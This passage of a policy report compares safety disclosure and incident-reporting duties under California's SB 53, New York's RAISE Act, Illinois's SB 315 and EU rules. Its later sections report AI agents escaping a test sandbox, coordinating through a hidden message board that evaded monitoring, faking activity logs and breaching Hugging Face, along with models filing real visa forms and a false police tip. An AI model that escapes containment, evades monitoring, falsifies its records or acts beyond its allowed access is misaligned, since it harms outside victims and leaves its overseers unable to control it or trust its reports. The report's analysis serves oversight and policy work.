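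Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. That risk is a good reason to require even what companies already do.

The opponents' best argument was about which developers SB 53 covered. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out that small companies can build dangerous models, and that the governor's own experts had advised against tests based on a developer's size. SB 53 did depart from that advice by adding a revenue test. The opponents also wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. In July, Chamber of Progress objected more broadly that published reports could expose a model's weaknesses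 to attackers and a company's methods to its rivals. Developers may redact such information, but the association feared that even explaining a redaction could reveal too much.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law kept SB 1047's requirements for published safety documents and incident reports, its whistleblower protections, and its plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the oversight board. It also dropped a rule that would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether their customers were training a covered model.

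### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any transparency duties, so the act's transparency duties can't have come from SB 53. The bill was also tougher than the final version of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the New York bill protected employees and contractors who reported problems, and carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

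Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. New York adopted California's revenue test, lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and added loss of control to the listed risks. It kept its shorter deadline for incident reports. According to CSIS, an early version of the bill had required outside evaluation, but legislators removed this after fierce opposition from industry.

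Illinois followed the same model but also requires independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, the only state to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS also reports that important state legislators coordinated their work.

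### Good first steps, or the most industry would accept?

Later laws may have converged on transparency because people agreed it was the right place to start. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, yet MultiState observed that the principles her group proposed closely resembled that bill. SB 53 also passed two Assembly committees with no votes against it. The agreement extends beyond the United States. CSIS found that every framework it compared, including the EU's, involved risk assessment, risk reduction and a published safety framework.

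The frameworks' agreement is not independent confirmation that transparency works, because many of the same people worked on several of them. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. CSIS also describes a process of "coevolution", in which companies, academics and campaigners took part in parallel debates and influenced one another.

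The alternative explanation is that transparency was as much as industry would accept. The experts recommended both disclosure and outside assessment, but legislators in California and New York kept only disclosure. If expert advice had determined what the laws required, legislators should have kept both. The committee's statement that legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opposition is direct evidence for this explanation. CSIS concludes that the most widely accepted measures are a minimum common denominator.

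But the industry was divided. Anthropic had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, and legislators settled on $500 million, so on this point the law is weaker than a leading developer was willing to accept. The trade associations, which also represent companies that don't build frontier models, probably did more than Anthropic to limit the bill. Illinois's audits show that the limit was political and could change within a year.

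Expert agreement best explains why all three laws contain transparency duties, while industry resistance best explains why California and New York went no further. The evidence argument gives other governments a reason to begin with transparency, but the narrow scope of the two states' laws is not evidence that transparency is enough.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The 99–1 vote in July 2025 ended an attempt to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Trump administration kept opposing such laws. That month, its *AI Action Plan* recommended limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules. SB 53 immediately became "a top target in Washington", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

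In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining possible funding restrictions. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state rules.

Supporters of pre-emption, in which a higher authority overrides a lower one's laws, argue that state rules can affect the whole country. Kevin Frazier, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that a developer can't afford to train a separate model for each state, so one state's demands can change the model everyone uses. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the California and New York bills risked breaching constitutional limits on states'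 power to burden interstate commerce, because the costs to other states would far outweigh the local benefits.

Both arguments are stronger against rules on how to build a model than against rules on disclosure. A developer doesn't have to retrain a model to publish a safety framework, and it can use much of the same document in all three states. Some duplication remains, since the states have different deadlines for reporting incidents and only Illinois requires audits. A single federal law would remove those differences, but it could also lower the standard, as happened when weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger state efforts.

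Federal proposals to pre-empt state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. SB 53 would probably not qualify, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, because it places duties specifically on AI companies. But California did prepare for a national standard by letting its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, designate federal rules as an alternative way to comply with SB 53 if they are at least as strict. The state also used pre-emption itself, barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

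The administration's position softened slightly after the release of Mythos, but the review of new models that the White House had considered did not become compulsory. CSIS reports that the executive order issued in June 2026 only created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their models. The order did not replace the state laws or create a federal duty to publish.

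Congress appears not to have passed a replacement since. On 10 November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still described the federal government as grappling with these questions, and offered California's experience as evidence for a future national policy. This suggests that the state laws still stand in December 2026. The threats to them are lawsuits, the loss of federal funding and a pre-emption plan that Congress has yet to adopt.

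## What must developers disclose about safety as a matter of routine?

SB 53 requires large developers to routinely disclose a safety framework, a transparency report and confidential summaries of internal risk. New York and Illinois copied these duties with some changes. The EU requires much more detail, but most of it goes to officials, not the public.

### The safety framework

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

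- following national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
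- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- running the company so that staff carry out these processes;
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The developer decides what to write under each heading. One company might set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. Another might wait until a model could help an expert design a new one, and so add safeguards later. Both frameworks would satisfy SB 53. The statute also leaves "extensively" undefined, so each company judges when its internal use is extensive enough to need a review. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to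 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the clause on third parties "a self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to hire an auditor.

The list still has some force because a company must address every subject on it, including awkward ones. A framework that omitted internal use, for example, would violate the statute, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days of making it. The wording appears to allow a company to relax a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 15 June and publish the revised framework on 1 July. The company would also have to publish a transparency report on the day of release, though, and an alert reader might notice that it didn't match the published framework.

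### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but these details need not reveal whether the model is dangerous.

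Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. SB 53 does not require them to publish individual test scores, explain how they ran the tests, or show how hard they tried to draw out the model's capabilities. A developer could report that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, and readers would have no way to judge the tests. The statute encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in these reports.

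The statute treats a model as released, or "deployed", once the developer makes it available to any third party for use, so even a preview for a few selected customers requires a report. Giving the model to an outside body mainly for evaluation or development does not require one.

Developers have more freedom over updates. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that improves a model in many small steps could therefore go a long time without publishing a new report, even if the steps added up to a large change.

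### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Large developers send their internal-risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they tell the Office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The Office does not have to agree to that schedule. It must give access to the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know.

The duty applies to "any assessment", so it arises only if the developer has made one. A developer cannot easily avoid making one, because its framework must cover assessing internal risk and it must follow that framework. However, the statute sets no minimum content for the summaries. It requires the Office to review incident reports but not the summaries, and it gives the Office no express power to demand the full assessment.

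The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such documents could contain information that would threaten public safety. This is a good reason to withhold the summaries themselves, but it does not explain why the Office's annual public report must cover incidents and need not include even an anonymised account of internal use. As the law stands, the public may learn nothing about the risks of a powerful unreleased model until the company releases it, although a few officials will learn about them earlier.

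### How the law binds without setting a standard

Because a large developer must follow its own framework, the wording of the framework determines what the state can enforce. If a company promises that outside experts will test every model for hacking skills before release, and then skips the tests, it has broken SB 53, even though the law does not itself require outside testing. If the company had promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. The main pressure against such vague wording comes from customers, journalists and rivals, who can compare frameworks.

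The rule against false statements is harder to evade through careful drafting, because even a company with an almost empty framework could not announce safety tests that it was not running. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both prohibitions extend beyond the documents that the law requires, so a blog post or an executive's interview could violate them.

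A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest report of a careful test would probably qualify even if it later proved wrong, but a claim that contradicted the company's own results would not. Omissions are less clear because the statute does not specify when leaving out a worrying result makes a summary misleading, and a court may have to decide.

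Developers may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted protocol. SB 53 gives no routine right to do so, so the Attorney General would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get the full text. Until then, nobody outside the company can check whether a redaction was necessary.

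The penalty of up to $1 million depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest figure at which the penalty can apply, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $300 million for the larger company. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a broken promise that affected five models might cost $1 million or $5 million. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a large company, but a proven false statement could damage its reputation and help people who sue it under other laws.

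### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company earned $2 billion in 2026 and starts training a model in February 2027, planning to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, it becomes a large frontier developer as soon as training begins. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. The table lists what the law would require of it.

| Date | Event | Document | Reader | Deadline |
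|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Training starts | Safety framework | Public | 1 February, with no grace period |
| 1 May | Staff start using the model to write code, and the company assesses the risk | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | 30 June, then quarterly for further assessments |
| 15 June | The company relaxes a threshold | Revised framework and justification | Public | 15 July |
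| 1 August | Outside evaluators test the model | None | None | None |
| 1 September | Customers get access | Transparency report with risk summaries | Public | 1 September |
| 1 November | The company releases a substantially modified version | New transparency report | Public | 1 November |
| By 1 February 2028 | Annual review of the framework | Revised framework, if the company makes a material change | Public | 30 days after the change |

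A critical safety incident at any point would require a separate report. A company with $50 million in revenue that trained the same model would have to produce only the basic transparency reports in September and November, along with any incident reports.

For the first seven months, the public would have only the general framework and no document about this particular model, even though the company's staff had been using the model for four of those months.

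### What New York and Illinois changed

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended RAISE Act, which replaced the earlier text entirely. Comparisons written in 2025 therefore describe the earlier version, which had maximum penalties ten times as high, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
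|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject | Describes the developer's approach |
| Alternative schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer chooses | State office must agree | State agency must agree |
| Risk summaries at release | No set format | No set format | Machine-readable |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
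| Published audit report | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's addition of the words "in detail" could prove the most useful change to the framework requirement, because it gives the Attorney General stronger grounds than California's wording does to argue that a vague framework does not comply. But the act does not define how much detail is enough.

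New York also gave more power to the body that receives the documents, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share summaries of internal risk with other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows this only for incident reports and employees' complaints. The office can also make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. New York could therefore require better disclosure without passing a new act, but it could not use this power to order a company to make a model safer.

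New York and Illinois require disclosure statements in which a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. A company that fails to file one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries to make developers' claims easier to check. These would help researchers compare many models, but the Illinois General Assembly did not prescribe common headings or measures, so developers may still describe their results in incompatible ways. The audit report will be a more important addition. From 2028, a large developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, so someone outside the company will be able to read what it removed.

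Illinois requires transparency reports a year before it requires frameworks. During that year, large developers must summarise risk assessments made under frameworks that the state does not yet require. This should cause few difficulties, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework. Latham & Watkins expect companies that comply with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin.

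### The EU sends the detail to a regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes the legal duties, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies may choose another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signing and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

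A signatory's framework must go further than a Californian one. The company must define tiers of risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast, which has no equivalent in the American laws, could give a regulator months of warning. At least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

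The company must complete its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the European market, and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of completing it. By the time of the launch it must also provide a Model Report, the EU's much fuller counterpart to a transparency report. Samwald and colleagues require this to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
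- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full capabilities drawn out;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

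The random examples address the problem with California's summaries by letting officials see whether a test was too easy, and whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it misunderstood the question. If a company could choose the examples itself, it could hide this information.

The Model Report must also explain how the company has used the model internally and how it expects to do so, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. California's quarterly summaries can reach officials earlier, and they also cover models that a company never sells.

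Companies must update a Model Report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update every six months. Companies may redact the copy they send to the AI Office only on the basis of national security law. The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim version.

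The public is entitled to much less of this material. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, and they need not do so for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. They must keep detailed records for at least ten years. A separate transparency chapter, which covers all general-purpose models, requires companies to supply technical documentation to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on their models within 14 days, but the Code only recommends publication.

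The documents that companies publish in California may have too little detail for the public to judge them. The AI Office receives more detail, but Europeans must trust it to read that material well and act on it. A company that operates in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules, so the AI Office can compare the company's public account in California with the unredacted evidence it holds. Any large difference might suggest that the company had misled the public.

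### What should reports on internal use contain?

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies in detail what developers should disclose about internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a set of disclosures in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They include models that are also available to the public. Earlier definitions covered only models confined to the company, so they missed released models that were also helping to build their successors.

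Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. The first is **capabilities**, which includes internal models' scores on tests of research and engineering skill, how far those models are ahead of public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing they use. Disclosing this would let outsiders see how fast AI was advancing inside the company. But rivals might learn of a new model long before its release, or put more computing into their own AI research to keep up. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators first and publishing them after a delay, or publishing broad figures instead.

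**Usage** covers the tasks that the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Disclosing this information would help outsiders estimate how much damage an internal accident could do, but it might also expose trade secrets or attract criticism. General descriptions can protect the secrets, but Charnock and colleagues concede that no format can prevent regulators from finding a company's practices alarming. This is a weak argument against disclosure, because the purpose of informing regulators is to let them react.

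Under **safety mitigations**, developers would describe how they monitor internal models, how they have tried to defeat their own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour. Publishing these details could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that a company can usually safely publish the methods it uses to shape a model's behaviour in training, but should describe the specific systems that catch violations only to trusted readers.

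Supporters of disclosure cite the work of David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. His work is better evidence for outside testing than for reporting, because he needed access to the systems. A written description might have helped him decide where to look, but it would not have revealed the flaws.

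Disclosures about **governance** include forbidden uses, who has access to the models, how staff can raise concerns, and how the company plans to respond to worrying behaviour. These disclosures would show whether a few insiders controlled a very powerful system. The most serious objection to requiring them is that a company that must publish its failings may stop looking for them. Another is that a company could use a rival's weaker practices to excuse its own. Confidential reviews would give companies less reason to stop looking, but the public would learn less.

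Charnock and colleagues recognise that developers may resist the full list, and pick out four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

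One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. This would preferably be a standalone report rather than an extra section in a system card, because a company may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. The company could publish a general version and send the details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

These questions would fit easily into the existing laws. SB 53 does not specify the contents of the summaries that developers already send to California, so a developer could answer the questions there. New York's office could probably require answers under its rule-making power. California's Office of Emergency Services has no equivalent power, so it would have to rely on developers' cooperation or wait for the legislature to act.

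Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff and time reporting would take, though they expect most of it to go into setting up the first report. They acknowledge that outsiders would find the answers hard to verify, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That could happen only if someone else obtained evidence contradicting the record. For a model used only inside the company, the evidence would have to come from an employee, an outside evaluator with access, or an incident the company could not hide.

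## What must developers report when something goes wrong?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but all three define the term in a way that excludes most failures that hurt no one. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a Californian official said that SB 53 did not require a report. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision by taking actions such as running code or using websites.) *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no such breakout has clearly met the definition so far.

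### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

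The first three categories require actual harm, so SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make a developer report stolen weights until someone is hurt. The second category is also hard to meet. If a model carried out a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage but injured no one, the attack would fall short of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can cover a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The California bill's final amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act also started with a wider definition. A spokesperson for the senator who wrote the act said the definition could include "events that haven't yet led to harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish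 line*. New York has since adopted California's definition.

### What a report contains and who sees it

In California, developers send their 15-day reports to the Office of Emergency Services. They can give the 24-hour warning of an imminent danger to another appropriate authority, such as the police.

The Office's reporting form is required to cover only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet the requirement in a paragraph, without explaining what caused the incident or what it had done to prevent another. It may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to. The statute gives the Office no express power to demand further information.

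Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, so a company attacked by an AI agent could alert the state directly. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public cannot request the reports, but the Office and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Office's annual summaries are due from January 2027, and the first may contain little if developers and officials continue to read the definition narrowly.

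### How the deadlines compare

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it, depending on the type of harm.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
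|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
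| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The most important difference is that the Code covers a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures no one. But the legal basis for this is weaker than for the other tiers. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition of a serious incident concerns injury, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding.

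### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they had inferred it might hold the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

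Mission Local reports that METR, the independent evaluator, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 had joined the attack. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes a talk in which two OpenAI employees reconstructed the events. OpenAI's monitoring missed the coordination, which an unrelated outage revealed about two months later. The company removed the message board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The agents began sharing their methods again and eventually reached Hugging Face.

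Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither statement explains which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

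Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three categories that require harm do not cover it, because the breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage. The fourth category has several conditions, and the breach had to meet all of them to qualify.

One condition is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the breach met this condition, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation has since found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so it probably does. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings.

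Another condition is that the deception took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox, not to find out whether its agents would escape and deceive the company. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that SB 53 excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach was far from anything that would kill dozens of people or cause $1 billion of damage. The state could reply that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that the agents did both on a small scale. Hundreds of agents that could do this to get test answers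 might do far more damage pursuing another goal. The statute does not explain how to measure an increase in risk, so Snow's conclusion is defensible but not the only reasonable one.

Arnold and Llerena also object that, under this definition, a developer has no duty to report an incident until it has established that the incident involved deception and raised the risk of a catastrophe, even though the purpose of a report is to find out such things.

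### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

SB 1047 would probably have required a report, assuming the models exceeded its compute threshold. The breach involved autonomous action and a critical failure of controls, two of the four kinds of incident the bill covered, and the bill did not require deception. OpenAI could still have argued that a theft of test answers did not demonstrably make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. Wiener told Mission Local he believed the bill would have applied, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress.

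Under SB 1047, the state might also have learned of the incident sooner. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, and the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the agents' message board counted as a critical failure of controls, OpenAI might have had to report it before the agents reached Hugging Face. A report would not by itself have stopped the agents, but officials could have asked whether the company's repair had worked.

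OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After the breach they called for a stronger SB 53.

### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirms, most likely because the company has signed the whole code of practice, with its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes both facts, but also that the AI Act's reporting duty may not cover this breach, because the duty applies to models on the market and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model.

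Experts disagree about whether the Act itself required a report. Küsters thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this breach but that future incidents may not be reportable. This is the better view because a released model was involved, and a breach by unreleased models alone would have no such link to the market.

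The AI Office could also ask for more than OpenAI had offered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

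OpenAI seems to have interpreted "serious incident" narrowly in at least one other case. In September, independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws, and a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another episode, in which agents spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. The Next Web writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not submit one. Outside researchers revealed both episodes, which shows a weakness in any reporting duty that depends on the developer noticing first.

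### Anthropic's disclosure and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken during testing. Hoefer (2026) describes two of them in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In July a model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay.

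Nobody appears to have been hurt in either case, so SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report. The false tip was more dangerous because police might have acted on it. It also shows the limits of a deadline that starts on discovery, because even if Anthropic reported the tip within days of noticing it, the police had already had it for about two months.

Other companies were slow to disclose incidents even after they knew about them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. SB 53 would not have solved this problem, because it requires developers to inform the state, not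 the victims.

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure within days. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to repair the harm quickly. At its first formal meeting, the task force chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a channel for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

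The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads.

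This definition fits the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach far better than SB 53's does. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system, but compliance is voluntary. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so the White House's demand for immediate disclosure seems to rest on political pressure. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill called FRONTIER would combine compulsory incident reporting with independent audits and override some state laws.

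### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara that proposes ways to close these gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from companies, government evaluators and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table lists the brief's seven recommendations alongside events that show why each might be needed.

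| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | California's officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began in an internal test, which the EU's law may exempt |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set limits on what outside investigators could examine |
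| Make it easier to trace agents to those responsible | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | SB 53 keeps reports confidential but offers no protection from penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | Agents rebuilt their message board two days after OpenAI removed it |

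The recommendations depend on one another. An investigator can do little if the company has deleted the relevant logs, and a repair plan is unlikely to work if nobody knows what caused the failure. EU rules covered only some of the recommendations. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI notes that the rules did not require an independent investigation or require the company to share what it had learned with other developers.

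### How many near misses should developers report?

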